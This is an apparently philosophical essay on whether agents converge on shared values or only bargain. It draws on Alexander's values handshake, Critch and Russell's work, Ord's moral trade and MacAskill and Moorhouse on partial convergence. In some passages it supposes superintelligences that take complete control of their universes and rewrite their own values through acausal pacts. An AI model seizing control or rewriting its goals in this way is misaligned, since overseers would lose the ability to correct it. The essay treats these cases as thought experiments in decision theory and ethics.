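Alexander's essay also describes what he calls a values handshake. In his example, an AI built by humans wants to turn the universe into paperclips, and it meets an AI built by aliens in the Andromeda galaxy that wants thumbtacks. A war would waste resources and might leave even the winner too weak to resist anyone else. There is also little point in fighting, because both AIs can predict who would win. If they agree that the paperclip AI has a 60% chance, they might both rewrite themselves as a new AI that wants paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60-40 mix. Alexander thinks this could work better than dividing the universe, because the new AI can use every resource for whichever product it suits and presents a united front to outsiders.

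Suppose we replace the thumbtacks with staples, and each parent builds a separate successor with the merged goal. Either successor would keep making staples even if the other vanished, or if its own choice weren't evidence of anything else. Each wants staples for their own sake, just as its parent wanted paperclips.

This was a trade followed by a change of values. The parents bargained, and neither ever found a reason to value the other's product. The successors share all their terminal values and have nothing left to bargain over, but they didn't converge through reflection, because they had these values from the start. An observer could learn this only from their history. If the paperclip AI's chance of winning had been 30%, the successors would care much more about staples, even though the arguments for staples would be no stronger.

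It might not even be possible to infer the odds from what the factories produce. Suppose a successor can make both products equally well and maximises 0.6 times the square root of paperclips plus 0.4 times the square root of staples. It will use 69% of its resources for paperclips, since 0.6² / (0.6² + 0.4²) ≈ 0.69. To get output in a 60-40 ratio, the parents would have to choose weights of about 0.55 and 0.45. If the successor instead valued each extra box of a product as much as the last, any weight above one half for paperclips would lead it to make only paperclips, so the staple AI would never have agreed to the deal.

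A bargain can sometimes be detected in a successor's behaviour. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) studies an agent that acts for two people who want different things. It starts from a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi about Pareto-optimal plans, meaning plans for which no alternative would be better for one person without being worse for the other. If the two people have the same beliefs, any such plan maximises a weighted sum of their utilities, with weights that never change. A successor built this way behaves exactly like an agent that has always cared about both things.

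Critch and Russell prove that the weights must shift over time when the two people have different beliefs. In their example, Alice and Bob build a robot to divide a cake they haven't seen. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90% sure it is red and Bob is 90% sure it is green. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If it gives a red cake to Alice and a green one to Bob, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer the second plan, which amounts to a bet on the colour.

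The rule is to multiply each person's weight by the probability they assigned to what the robot has observed. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake is red, Alice's weight becomes nine times Bob's. Giving her the whole cake then scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, against 20 for cutting it in half.

An observer could look for the same thing in the merged successors. Suppose that one of them starts to favour paperclips after learning that a certain star has planets, a fact that makes no difference to either product. An agent that simply loved both products would have little reason to do this, but it makes sense if the parents disagreed about whether the star had planets and the successor is settling their bet. If the parents agreed about everything except what to make, the observer won't find this sign.

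### Compromises within a single agent

A society can end up with the same mixture without making a deal with anyone. Suppose it gives a 60% probability to the view that only paperclips matter and 40% to the view that only staples do. If it maximises expected value, with the same diminishing returns as before, it will use 69% of its wire for paperclips, the same share as the merged successor.

The uncertain society and the merged successor differ in how much wire they would give up to learn which view is right. With 100 units of wire, the uncertain society expects a value of about 7.2, because it is bound to spend some of the wire on the wrong product. If it knew which view was right, it could get the same value from 52 units, so it should be willing to give up as many as 48 to find out. The merged successor wouldn't give up any, because it isn't unsure about anything. An argument that staples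 are worthless might persuade the uncertain society to stop making them, but the successor would see it as an argument against something it already wants.

The society is a single agent, so this isn't trade, although one could imagine its two views as delegates bargaining with each other. It isn't convergence yet either. Two societies in this position make the same products and have the same doubts, but they converge only if they would resolve those doubts in the same way.

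This case is harder if the uncertainty never ends. Suppose the society reflects for as long as it would endorse reflecting and is still at 60-40. From then on, it behaves just like the merged successor, except that it would respond to an argument that nobody will ever find.

The cake example raises a similar problem. Critch and Russell prove that a plan is Pareto-optimal for Alice and Bob exactly when it would be best for a single agent who believes that a weighted coin toss has put it either in a world where Alice's beliefs are true and only her utility counts, or in one where Bob's beliefs are true and only his utility counts. So the robot that settles their bet acts exactly like a robot that never served two people and is unsure whose utility counts. The second robot would have to treat the colour of a cake as evidence about whose utility counts, which is an odd belief, but its behaviour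 doesn't rule it out.

The veil of ignorance raises a related problem. In the 1950s Harsanyi imagined an impartial observer who ranks societies as if equally likely to be anyone in them, with that person's tastes as well as their circumstances. Suppose six societies love paperclips, four love staples, and all ten have equal resources. An observer equally likely to belong to any of them would give paperclips a weight of 0.6 and staples 0.4, and would again choose 69% paperclips.

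The difference lies in why the society sticks to this choice once it knows which society it is. A staple society might have concluded that its own tastes deserve no special weight, and come to want everyone's tastes satisfied. If the paperclip societies reach the same conclusion, all ten rank whole worlds in the same order, so their values have converged. But the staple society might only be honouring a deal it would have accepted before it knew which society it was, like someone who pays the $5 after the coin lands heads. In that case it has traded, and its partners include societies it might have been.

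Alexander uses counterfactual mugging to extend the second motive most of the way to ordinary morality. In his example, a poor man tells a rich man that God decided which of them would be rich. The poor man says that if their positions were reversed, he would have given the rich man charity, provided the rich man would do the same for him. Someone who would pay the $5 might pay here too. Alexander acknowledges that he skips some complications, such as whether the poor man can predict the rich man's thoughts and whether the poor man really made his decision before he knew he was poor.

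Even agents who reason from behind a veil may disagree. Issawiki's *The Hour I First Believed*, a page of comments on Alexander's essay, notes that it is unclear which situation counts as being behind the veil. Wei Dai has used this kind of reasoning to suggest that we might care less about leaving the resources of distant galaxies unused, while Holden Karnofsky has used it to give more weight to views that focus on the long-term future. An observer who might have been any person will choose differently from one who might have been any moral outlook. The observer also has to compare a staple-lover's gain from staples with a paperclip-lover's gain from paperclips, and two observers could do this differently.

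### Norms that anyone could work out

In *acausal normalcy*, Andrew Critch argues that distant civilisations are more likely to agree on general norms than to make deals with particular partners. He thinks respect for boundaries is a good candidate for such a norm. Boundaries include cell membranes, skin, garden fences and national borders, and respecting one means getting the consent of whoever is on the other side before crossing it. "Ask before you enter my home" seems a more important norm than "copy this season's fashions", and it is easier to imagine strangers everywhere arriving at it. By the same norm, aliens should get our consent before they visit the Earth.

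It may look as if the civilisations could never get started, since each has to think about what the others think about what it thinks. Critch's answer is that they can write proofs about one another instead of running simulations inside simulations. He relies on a result called Payor's Lemma. Let *x* be the statement that everyone supports a certain norm, and suppose we can prove this about the civilisations: if it is provable that "a proof of *x* would make *x* true", then *x* is true. It follows that they all support the norm:

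1. If *x* is true, then "if *x* is provable, *x* is true" is also true. This is trivial.
2. So if *x* is provable, "if *x* is provable, *x* is true" is provable as well.
3. By assumption, if "if *x* is provable, *x* is true" is provable, then *x* is true.
4. From steps 2 and 3, if *x* is provable, *x* is true.
5. Step 4 is now something we have proved, so it is provable.
6. By the assumption in step 3, *x* is true.

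The proof doesn't depend on what the civilisations want. A society that wants staples and one that wants paperclips could both satisfy the assumption and end up with the same norm, just as they could both have laws against theft. The result does depend heavily on the assumption, because a civilisation that isn't disposed to support norms under this condition gets no reason to start from the proof. Critch also doesn't expect AI systems to discover and obey such norms automatically.

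This is agreement about how to act, which could come from either a bargain or shared values. Critch deliberately leaves open whether the norms are terminal values. He thinks some beings probably hold them as means and others for their own sake, and that evolution and discussion can turn one into the other. A civilisation that respects boundaries only so that others will respect its own is taking part in a bargain with many parties. If several civilisations come to care about consent for its own sake through reflection, they have converged on that value, whatever else they disagree about.

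One could tell a change of values from a bargain by looking at how a civilisation treats neighbours too weak to respond, in cases where its choice is also no evidence of how others will act. A commenter on Critch's post suggests that the more powerful a being is, the less it gains from acausal cooperation, and that a being that knew it was all-powerful would probably have no interest in it. If such a being still asked permission before entering a neighbour's territory, it would presumably care about consent.

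The same commenter gives an example of why the distinction matters in practice. If our ancestors favoured monogamy only because it limited the spread of disease, we can cooperate with them without keeping the rule, now that we have tests and treatments. If they also valued it for its own sake, cooperating with them might require us to give it some weight even today. The commenter also thinks evidential cooperation implies a single best compromise, in which an agent's own values should have very little influence on what it does. If everyone followed this compromise, they would all act on the same principles while wanting different things, which is about as much agreement as is possible without their values converging.

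### Alexander's pact

In the last part of his essay, Alexander extends the values handshake to every universe. He supposes that life in each universe eventually creates a superintelligence that takes complete control, and that these superintelligences can trade acausally. For example, one that loves paperclips might spare a young civilisation if one that wants to protect sentient beings turns an uninhabited star into paperclips. Negotiating every trade would be laborious, so they join a pact in which each replaces its own values with an average of everyone's.

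Here the superintelligences trade and then replace their values, as the paperclip and thumbtack AIs do when they meet. Alexander says that each one joins out of pure self-interest. None of them has to find anything wrong with its old values. Afterward they would agree completely, and an observer who arrived then might well think that reason had led all great minds to the same conclusion.

Alexander then identifies the result with morality. If the pact maximises the total utility of everyone willing to join, it does what utilitarians say one should do. But a bargain weighted by strength wouldn't maximise total utility, since weak parties would count for less. He therefore suggests that the superintelligences may give extra weight to the weak, as insurance against the possibility that they could have been weak themselves. Oesterheld also argues for impartial weights, saying that partners need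 them to get all the available gains from trade. In both cases the weights look moral, but the reason to adopt them is that the parties expect to benefit.

Issawiki raises several doubts about a single pact that includes everyone. Two superintelligences might merge only with each other. Some may use a decision theory that gives them no reason to trade with universes they can't affect, and self-improvement may not change this. The others would then have no reason to take account of them. If most civilisations fail to give their AIs the values they intended, the average of those AIs' values will consist largely of mistakes. If every entity gets an equal share, those that multiply fastest will get the most. If each universe's ruler gets one share instead, it is unclear what to do about rulers whose values meant they could never have been strong.

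Mortals also have a role in the essay. They can't rewrite themselves, but they can try to become as much like the merged superintelligence as possible and do its will in their own universe, hoping that it will simulate and reward them after they die. Someone who does this only for the reward is trading, however good their conduct. If they would behave the same way after losing all hope of a reward, their values have changed.

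### Caring about a partner and reasoning as a team

Values can also change slowly, as a by-product of trade. Suppose the two societies exchange goods by ship for several centuries. The paperclip-makers' children grow up with staples in the house and staple-makers among their friends, and some of them come to value staples for their own sake, as the first traders did not. Like honesty that began as a means, this new value counts towards convergence only if it survives reflection. If both societies endorse their new values and want the same things as a result, they have converged, and trade helped cause it.

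Whether two societies' values converge also depends on what they care about. Someone who loves staples will keep making them even if the staple-makers switch to glue, while someone who loves the staple-makers will switch to glue too. If two societies each care about the other's satisfaction as much as their own, they rank all outcomes in the same order, so their values have converged, even though neither cares about the other's product itself. If each gives the other's satisfaction only a quarter of the weight of its own, their values are closer than before, but they still have something to bargain over.

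Game theorists describe concern for others as a change in payoffs. In the example where two distant societies can each split their wire or keep it all, splitting lowers a society's own payoff by 2.9 and raises the other's by 7.1. If a society adds *w* times the other's payoff to its own, it will split whenever *w* is greater than 2.9/7.1, or about 0.41, whatever the other does. A purely self-interested society will split only if its choice raises the probability that the other splits by more than the same 0.41. The thresholds match because both calculations multiply 7.1 by a weight, which is how much the society cares in the first case and how strongly the choices are connected in the second. A society that splits could therefore be acting from concern or self-interest, and only a case where its choice is no evidence of what the other will do would show which.

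Another possibility is team reasoning, which the game theorists Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden developed separately. Gold and Sugden, in *Theories of Team Agency*, point out that even an altruist acts on her own preferences. A team reasoner instead asks what *we* should do, finds the combination of actions that best serves the team's objective, and does her part in it. Gold (2014), in *Team Reasoning, Framing and Cooperation*, explains that her action is then rational because the team's action is rational. In the example, the total is highest when both societies split, so each of them splits.

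Agents can have identical values and still lack a way of acting together, which is why team reasoning isn't just a stronger form of altruism. Suppose that two societies have converged completely and want to make compatible stationery. If both choose design A, the result is worth 2 to each of them, if both choose design B, it is worth 1, and if they choose differently, it is worth nothing. They obviously ought to choose A, but standard game theory implies only that each should choose the design it expects the other to choose. Greater concern for each other doesn't help, because it only doubles the payoffs to 4, 2 and 0. Team reasoners can simply see that A is best for both of them and choose it.

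Team reasoning is neither convergence nor trade. A paperclip-maker could reason as a member of a team and still want only paperclips. The team needs an objective, and if its members want different things, they have to decide how much each member's interests count. The AIs in Alexander's essay decide this by estimating who would win a war. If the members come to want the team's objective for its own sake, their values have also converged.

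Bacharach and Sugden disagree about what a team reasoner should do when she can't be sure that others see themselves as part of the team, so team reasoners may respond to the tests in different ways. One who needs assurance will stop making staples when nobody reciprocates, as a trader would. Another might carry on because a gift from one side still raises the total from 20 to 24.1. Bacharach thought that whether people think as a "we" depends partly on how they see the situation. Someone may do so when struck by how much both sides could gain, but not when struck by the risk of a double-cross. A society could therefore stop making staples because it saw its position differently, without any change in its values or in the terms of a deal.

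We can't identify the motive from choices in a single kind of situation, however long the record. For any pattern of behaviour, we can write down payoffs that would lead ordinary self-interested agents to follow it, such as 1 for each agent if everyone follows the pattern and 0 otherwise. The tests are informative because they change the situation.

### Whether there is a clean line

Tom Davidson holds that people who strike a bargain have not converged, and he is right whenever the parties have definite values. If two societies rank all possible worlds in the same order and agree about the facts, neither can offer the other anything. At most they need to coordinate, as with the two designs.

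The condition about the facts is easy to overlook. Suppose two societies both want there to be as many paperclips as possible, no matter where, and jointly own two stores of wire. They disagree about which method would make the most paperclips from each store, and neither can persuade the other.

| | The northern society expects | The southern society expects |
|---|---|---|
| **First store, method A** | 10 boxes | 5 boxes |
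| **First store, method B** | 2 boxes | 6 boxes |
| **Second store, method A** | 6 boxes | 2 boxes |
| **Second store, method B** | 5 boxes | 10 boxes |

If they toss a coin for each store, both expect 11.5 boxes in total. If the northern society chooses the method for the first store and the southern society chooses it for the second, both expect 15. The second arrangement is a bargain between societies with identical values, so bargaining doesn't prove that the parties' values differ unless we know that they have the same beliefs. Perhaps careful thinkers would come to agree about the facts too, but Critch and Russell's result is about disagreements that persist when each side knows what the other believes.

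The merged successors and Alexander's pact give little support to Owen Cotton-Barratt's suspicion that there may be no clean line between a bargain and a change of values. In both cases, the agents bargained first, and then they or their successors had different values. The behaviour at the end is ambiguous, but we can tell the two stages apart because we can say what each agent wanted throughout.

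His suspicion is much more plausible for agents that haven't worked out what they want. Imagine a paperclip society that began making staples as part of a bargain and has never asked itself whether it likes them. It takes some pride in a well-made staple and would feel uneasy about closing the factories, though that might be only because it dislikes breaking its word. If it learned that the staple-makers had never existed, it would have to think about whether to continue. Suppose also that its conclusion would depend on what it considered first, and that it would endorse either order. If it started with how the bargain began, it would conclude that it had only ever made staples to keep the bargain, and it would close the factories. If it started with its pride in the work, it would conclude that it had come to love staples, and it would keep the factories open.

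Asking whether this society would carry on without a partner doesn't help, because the answer depends on which thought comes first. The society has no hidden preference for the tests to reveal, so learning more about it as it is now wouldn't settle whether its behaviour is a bargain or the expression of a new value.

The sharp line between trade and convergence therefore depends on the premise that agents know their own values. Cotton-Barratt accepted this premise for the simple case when he said that trade between people who understand what they want is not convergence. Agents can know what they want only if their values are definite. If an agent has definite values but is mistaken about them, the line still exists, and the agent could use the tests to find out which side it is on. For example, a society that believes it is only keeping a bargain might discover, when its partner disappears,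 that it can't bring itself to stop. But if the society's values are indefinite, it may have to decide whether it wants staples, and until it does, it is too early to call what it is doing either "trade" or "convergence".

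## What depends on whether agents converge or trade

An observer of the two stationery societies may never find out whether they share values or are keeping a bargain, but the difference matters to anyone deciding which society should own all the factories. If both have come to value paperclips and staples equally, either owner would run the factories the same way. If they are keeping a bargain, the staple-makers would stop making paperclips once they owned everything, because the paperclip-makers would have nothing left to offer.

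The same question arises about power over the whole future. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, report that a surprising number of people, including some with quite antirealist views, think even a world under a single ruler would have a good chance of turning out nearly as well as it could. They expect the ruler to reflect, work out what is best and want to do it. This makes sense if nearly everyone would converge on the right values and act on them, which MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt. (For an antirealist, "right" can mean whatever one would endorse after reflection.) If only some people would reach those values, it matters whether they have any power.

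Suppose trade makes the value of the future equal to the square root of the share of power held by people with the right values. Even a 1% share then gives 10% of the possible value. The table compares choosing a ruler at random with giving everyone equal power.

| Share of people who would reach the right values | Expected value under one random ruler | Value if everyone has equal power |
|---|---|---|
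| 1% | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 25% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.95 |

OscarD, commenting on the summary, explained that concentrating power doesn't change the average share that ends up in good hands, but it makes the outcome riskier, which is bad if the first few per cent of power do the most good. MacAskill confirmed that this was the argument he and Moorhouse had intended. If value were proportional to power, the two columns would be identical. Moorhouse suggested that spreading power might help even then, by giving each person more partners to trade with, though he had not thought this through. OscarD added that people who seek power probably have worse values than average.

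### Trading for moral reasons

In *Moral Trade*, Ord (2015) defines moral trade as trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. In his main example, Victoria is a vegetarian because she wants to reduce the suffering of farmed animals. Her friend Paul gives 10% of his income to fight global poverty, but he doesn't think animals matter morally and finds eating meat a bit more convenient. They agree that Paul will become a vegetarian and Victoria will give 1% of her income to fight poverty. Either can end the deal at any time, and once a year they ask each other how it is going.

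Paul thinks several hundred dollars a year for the poor is well worth a small inconvenience. Victoria, who used to give about $100 a year, roughly doubles her effect on animal suffering at a modest cost. Both think the deal makes the world better, although neither has changed their mind about animals or poverty.

Moral trade can work even when people are directly opposed on an issue. Suppose Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun rights, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun control. They both like Oxfam, so they agree to give it the $2,000 instead. The deal can still work if they disagree about some of the facts. If each thinks their own side's campaigners are twice as effective as the other side's, each expects the two original donations together to do as much good as $500 for their own side. They should still prefer Oxfam if a dollar there does more than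 a quarter as much good as a dollar for their campaign.

What people gain from a deal depends on what would have happened without it. Ord imagines two people who would achieve more by working together on one project, though each would rather work alone on their own project than join the other's. Suppose each gets 5 from working alone, 12 if the other person joins their project, and 4 if they join the other person's. Neither will agree simply to join the other's project, but both should agree to let a coin toss decide which project they work on, since that gives each an expected 8 rather than 5.

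Trust is the main practical obstacle. Victoria has to trust that Paul isn't secretly eating meat, which she could in principle check. She also has to trust that he wouldn't have become a vegetarian anyway, which is hard even for Paul to know. Ord calls this second kind counterfactual trust, and says it is harder in ordinary trade between friends, because they already want each other to get what they want.

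Victoria therefore has to work out whether Paul is only keeping a bargain or his values are changing. If he was already coming to care about animals, she is paying him for nothing. The deal itself might also change his values. Ord cites Aristotle's view that people become just or brave by doing just or brave things, even if at first they do them for the wrong reasons. After ten years without meat, Paul might refuse to go back to it. If he endorsed that refusal on reflection, their values would have moved closer, and he would still avoid meat if Victoria stopped paying.

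Ord also mentions John Rawls's distinction between a *modus vivendi*, in which people cooperate because it suits their separate purposes, and an overlapping consensus, in which they cooperate for what Rawls calls the right reasons. Victoria and Paul have a modus vivendi, so Paul may start eating meat again if Victoria loses her income.

A moral trade makes things better according to the people who make it, but not necessarily according to anyone else. It could make things worse according to the true moral view, if there is one. Ord thinks this is unlikely to happen systematically, because he expects people's moral views to cluster near the truth. This argument is weaker if MacAskill and Moorhouse are right that the truth would strike most people as alien.

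### Partial convergence plus trade

In Forethought's longer essay, MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that the most likely route to a future that achieves most of its potential value is partial convergence followed by trade. In this scenario, a minority, perhaps one person in a million (about 8,000 people today), reaches the right values and bargains with everyone else.

Trade could work well if the groups want different things. Most people might be almost fully satisfied if the Milky Way became a pleasant version of the world they know. A smaller group of total utilitarians might want as much happiness as possible and not care where it is. If the first group takes the Milky Way and the second takes every other galaxy within reach, both get nearly everything they want. Groups could also gain from trade because they differ in how patient they are, how much risk they will accept, or which stars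 and planets they value most. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect superintelligent AI to make such deals easier by finding them, negotiating them with little effort and enforcing the contracts.

Two groups can sometimes use the same resources to serve both their goals. If one cares only about bliss and the other mainly about wisdom, they might create beings who are blissful and wise. MacAskill and Moorhouse call this a hybrid good. Suppose each group owns 50 galaxies and values every extra galaxy as much as the last. If each group considers a galaxy of blissful sages 90% as good as a galaxy of its own ideal, filling all 100 galaxies with sages is worth as much to each group as 90 galaxies of its ideal, compared with 50 if they don't cooperate. If the sages are only 40% as good, cooperating is worth only 40, so each group does better using its own galaxies for its own ideal.

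Values of this kind are linear in resources, meaning that twice the resources bring twice the value. MacAskill and Moorhouse are pessimistic about trade between groups with linear values. Each group's best use of a galaxy is probably very specific, so a mixture is likely to be much worse by both groups' values. A group with linear values also has no units it would lose little by giving away, unlike the paperclip-makers, whose last few boxes hardly mattered to them.

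Moving people's views closer together can even reduce what they gain from trade. In another of MacAskill and Moorhouse's examples, Annie and Bob both think worship is the most important thing, but they worship different gods, while Claudia cares mostly about the environment. Annie and Bob's values look more alike, but each probably has more to gain from a deal with Claudia, since nobody can devote the same act of worship to both gods. Partial convergence is therefore most useful when it gives the right values to people who would otherwise have had no part in the bargain, and less useful when it leaves everyone competing for the same things.

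It is hard to predict how many people would have linear values. Bostrom thinks human values are easy to satisfy with limited resources, since we would much rather be certain of one galaxy than have a 1% chance of a hundred. But greater wealth might change which of our preferences matter. Suppose someone gets 20√*x* utility from spending *x* on themselves and *y* utility from giving *y* to a cause. They will spend 100 on themselves before giving anything away, but with an income of a million they will give away 999,900.

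A person's slowest-diminishing preference may not be altruistic, so people in a very rich future may be less generous than the argument seems to predict. Some might want to collect galaxies, or to have ever more blissful copies of themselves. Forethought estimates that billionaires hold about $16 trillion, which would yield $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and that they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income. MacAskill and Moorhouse guess very roughly that altruists would be ten times as common among people with approximately linear values as among people in general. If one person in 1,000 were an altruist, one in 100 of those with linear values would be, and the other 99 would be the hardest people to trade with.

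The rules and timing of the bargain also affect its result, though this matters much less if everyone will end up wanting the same thing. A majority could ban something that it cares little about and a minority values greatly, much as most rich countries ban psychedelic drugs. Many people today would settle for things that a slightly richer society could easily give them, but once they have those things they may hold out for more galaxies. People also don't yet know what they would want after reflection, so they may be more willing to commit to a fair process now than once they know.

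### Threats

Bargaining also creates an opportunity for extortion. If Bob cares about some harm and Alice doesn't, Alice can threaten to cause it unless he gives her resources. In an ordinary trade, Bob does at least as well as he would have if Alice had never existed, but after a threat he may do worse whether or not he gives in. If Alice and Bob ranked all possible worlds in the same order, carrying out the threat would be as bad by her values as by his, and she would have no reason to make it.

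A few threats could outweigh a great deal of successful trade. Suppose people use 1% of all resources to carry out threats and the other 99% to do good. If a unit of resources can do as much harm as good, the result is 99 − 1 = 98% of the possible value. If it can do 100 times as much harm as good, the result is 99 − 100 = −1%, which is worse than an empty universe. People with the right values may also be less willing to make threats, so they could lose most of their resources even if nobody carried a threat out.

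MacAskill and Moorhouse consider what happens on several kinds of moral view, assuming that threats consume a small but meaningful share of resources. Some views place an upper limit on how good the future can be. Some count goods and harms separately, so more goods can't make up for more harms.

| If the right moral view is this | With some threats carried out | With threats prevented |
|---|---|---|
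| Value has an upper limit, and goods can make up for harms of similar size | A very good future is likely | Likely |
| Value has an upper limit, but harms count much more than goods | Unlikely | Likely |
| Goods have an upper limit and count separately from harms | Unlikely | Likely |
| Value has no upper limit, and harms don't count much more than goods | Uncertain, and unlikely without hybrid goods | Unlikely without hybrid goods |
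| Value has no upper limit, and harms count much more than goods | Unlikely | Unlikely without hybrid goods |

MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that preventing threats that could destroy value would be worthwhile even if it required considerable sacrifices. They also suggest giving a small share of resources to people whose values are easily satisfied, since others would give up very little. But it may be difficult to write a law against threats. Existing laws forbid blackmail and threats of violence, but they don't cover every threat that could destroy value, and MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that there is an objective way to draw the line.

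### How good the future might be

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill thought that the future, if humanity survives, would on average have less than 1% of its potential value. The arguments about convergence and trade first raised his estimate to nearly 10%, and closer analysis then lowered it slightly, to between 5% and 10%. In their summary, MacAskill and Moorhouse describe this as his own best guess and note that his optimism sets aside risks of suffering on an enormous scale.

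The average could mean that we are confident of a future with 7% of its potential, or that we have a 7% chance of a nearly perfect future and otherwise get almost nothing. Forethought's *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* considers someone who is about 90% sure that we are effectively doomed and otherwise fairly sure that things will go very well. That person has little chance to influence the outcome. With the model's numbers, this kind of uncertainty makes work on improving the future look about half as promising. Convergence could produce this split if reflection leads either nearly everyone or hardly anyone to the right values. A bargain allows more outcomes between these extremes, which gives people more chance to affect the result.

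One critic of the series argued that moral trade is important only if some people but not all reach the right values and those people have significant power, which is perhaps an unlikely combination. The first condition doesn't seem so unlikely, since one person in a million would be enough. The need for power is a stronger objection, because it is unclear how much such a tiny group could bargain for when most others have linear values or are willing to make threats.

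The critic also objected to measuring futures on a scale that starts at zero, because a future full of suffering would be worse than nothing, and giving humanity more power might make such a future more likely. Moorhouse has said they left bad futures out to keep the argument focused, not because they consider such futures very unlikely. Even so, the omission makes it hard to draw conclusions from an average of 5–10%, especially when a few threats could make the total negative.

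OscarD also suggested that a few people who sincerely look for what is right could gradually persuade everyone else. This would be neither moral trade nor everyone reaching the same view independently. Moorhouse replied that bad ideas may spread more easily than good ones, even among people who reason well. OscarD thought a slow pull towards the truth might still win in the long run, provided that true ideas are not worse at spreading.

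### Acting as if convergence holds

If people don't converge, someone who wants the future to go well by their own values seems to have a reason to seek power for themselves. MacAskill and Moorhouse respond that such a person should mostly act as if humans, aliens and AIs would broadly converge, because they could do more good if that were true.

MacAskill and Moorhouse give an example with no convergence, in which you have a billionth of all power and the future is on course to have a hundred-millionth of the value it would have if you had all the power. After a very successful career of seeking power, you have a hundred times as much, and the value of the future rises to about a millionth. If instead there is broad convergence, an 80% chance of survival, and an expected 10% of the possible value if we survive, then raising the chance of survival by one in 100,000 would also add a millionth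 (0.1 × 0.00001). They think a person who devotes their life to raising that chance can do better than that.

If you could raise the chance of survival by one in 10,000, you would add ten times as much as you could by seeking power without convergence. Working on survival would then be better unless you thought that no convergence was more than ten times as likely as broad convergence. This assumes that we can measure the value of the future on the same scale in both cases. MacAskill and Moorhouse also admit that the argument fails for people who are already extremely powerful, though these are the people whose ambitions matter most. Someone with a thousandth of all power who increased it a hundredfold would have a tenth, and no ordinary career in reducing risks could add as much.

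They offer a second reason, which they call much more debatable. If there is broad convergence, MacAskill expects he would come to care strongly about what happens on a cosmic scale. Without it, he expects his reflected values to be closer to common sense, so less would be at stake for him.

Cotton-Barratt had given a 40% chance that not even humans converge, but he similarly thought we should heavily discount this possibility when making practical decisions. If it is true, even a world we save is unlikely to be close to what any one of us would ultimately want. He added that his own future self might want something quite different from what he would want now, so he had little reason to prefer one of those imperfect worlds to another.

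Suppose that saving the world is worth 1 if humans converge and 0.01 if they don't. The 40% possibility then accounts for less than 1% of what is at stake (0.4 × 0.01 / (0.4 × 0.01 + 0.6 × 1) ≈ 0.007). A commenter raised four objections to discounting it in this way:

- People's reflected values would probably still be related to their present views, culture and background, so the people around us might end up closer to us than strangers would.
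- Reflected values might be partly selfish, or partial to particular people. Your present and future selves could then agree with each other much more than either agrees with a stranger.
- Even if people's values don't converge, they could all get close to what they want through trade, or you and people like you could end up controlling most of the future.
- Whether people converge is a logical fact, and it is hard to say how an agent should act when it is uncertain about logic.

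The third objection shows how much the discount depends on there being no trade. If compromise could secure half of the possible value without convergence, the case without convergence would account for 25% of what is at stake (0.4 × 0.5 / (0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 1)) instead of less than 1%. Cotton-Barratt accepted that he might have prudential reasons to prefer some outcomes, and that his moral picture of them should probably look quite different too.

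He called the fourth objection a great point, but the exchange went no further. What a given kind of mind would conclude from given evidence and a given way of reflecting is a logical fact, like whether the millionth digit of π is even. Suppose 1,000 distant civilisations all reason as Cotton-Barratt does and prepare only for convergence. They will all be right or all be wrong if the same logical fact holds everywhere, whereas some would be right if the answer varied by chance from place to place. An agent that cares only about expected value wouldn't mind the risk of all being wrong together, but one that wanted at least some civilisations to be ready for either answer would discount the possibility of non-convergence less.

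### Reasons to respect cosmic norms

The cosmic host's norms may be some evidence of moral truth if its members reached the same values through reflection. If they struck a bargain instead, this reason to defer to the norms mostly disappears, since traders can agree on terms that none of them thinks are right. But Bostrom gives several other reasons to respect cosmic norms.

One reason is prudential, since how well our own interests fare might depend on whether we follow the norms. This reason fits a bargain at least as well as it fits convergence, because a party that breaks a bargain can expect to lose what it was getting in return. However, Bostrom notes that some prudential reasons may depend on uncertainty that our descendants won't share. For example, an agent might support, as insurance, a norm that protects the weak, but its descendants would not have that reason if they knew they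 were strong. They would still support the norm if they had come to value protecting the weak for its own sake.

Other reasons are moral but don't depend on the host being right. If everyone else in your sleeping compartment on a train wants the window open, you may have a reason to leave it open even if you are strong enough to close it. A guest may have a reason to follow odd house rules, and an immigrant may have a reason to obey a mildly harmful law even when nobody would notice a violation. Bostrom calls these reasons derivative. They would still hold if the norms turned out to be a bargain, since it hardly matters why your fellow passengers want the window open. But they would be weaker if the passengers had reached their agreement by shutting someone out of the compartment.

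Bostrom also suggests that cosmic norms, or an idealised version of them, might be part of what makes moral claims true. Someone who thinks morality is a kind of agreement could accept this even if the norms came from a bargain. But Bostrom allows that the norms may reflect preferences weighted by power or resources, and it would be strange if cruelty became right because cruel agents had gained more resources. An idealised version could correct for differences in power, but we would then need a reason to prefer that idealisation to others.

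The weights matter only if the members disagree, because all the schemes would give the same result if everyone had converged. Suppose the paperclip-makers have 90% of the people and 10% of the energy in the cosmos, and the staple-makers have the rest. Paperclips get a weight of 90% if each person has one vote, 50% if each civilisation does, and 10% if each joule of energy does. Bostrom lists all three schemes, along with giving more votes to older or more powerful civilisations, and says we shouldn't insist on whichever seems fairest to us if the cosmic order uses another.

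### Whether human values have a short description

Cotton-Barratt points out that if many minds would converge with us, human values can be specified briefly. Instead of listing everything we value, we could describe the kind of mind that would come to value it. This would contradict the view, held by many writers, that we care about so many things, including friendship, fairness, beauty and novelty, that any short description would leave out something essential.

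Mathematicians measure the complexity of something by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. The digits of π go on forever without an obvious pattern, but a short program can generate them. A short program could also generate our values if evolved social intelligence and moral reflection are both fairly simple to describe, as Cotton-Barratt suspects, though it would be of little use to anyone who couldn't run it.

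The description can be short even if convergence is incomplete. If reflection led evolved social minds to any of 1,000 different sets of values, we could identify ours by adding its number on a list of those sets to the description, which takes only about 10 binary digits. If the minds differed over 50 independent yes-or-no questions, 50 digits would be enough to pick out one of about a quadrillion possible sets. Human values would be very complex in this sense only if reflection left a vast number of independent questions open, or if the answers depended on a great many details of human history.

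A cosmic bargain might also have a short description, such as "the Nash bargain among all evolved social minds". That could specify what those minds had agreed to do, but not what humans want. Our values would be one small contribution to the bargain, and identifying them would still require a separate description, which might be short or long.
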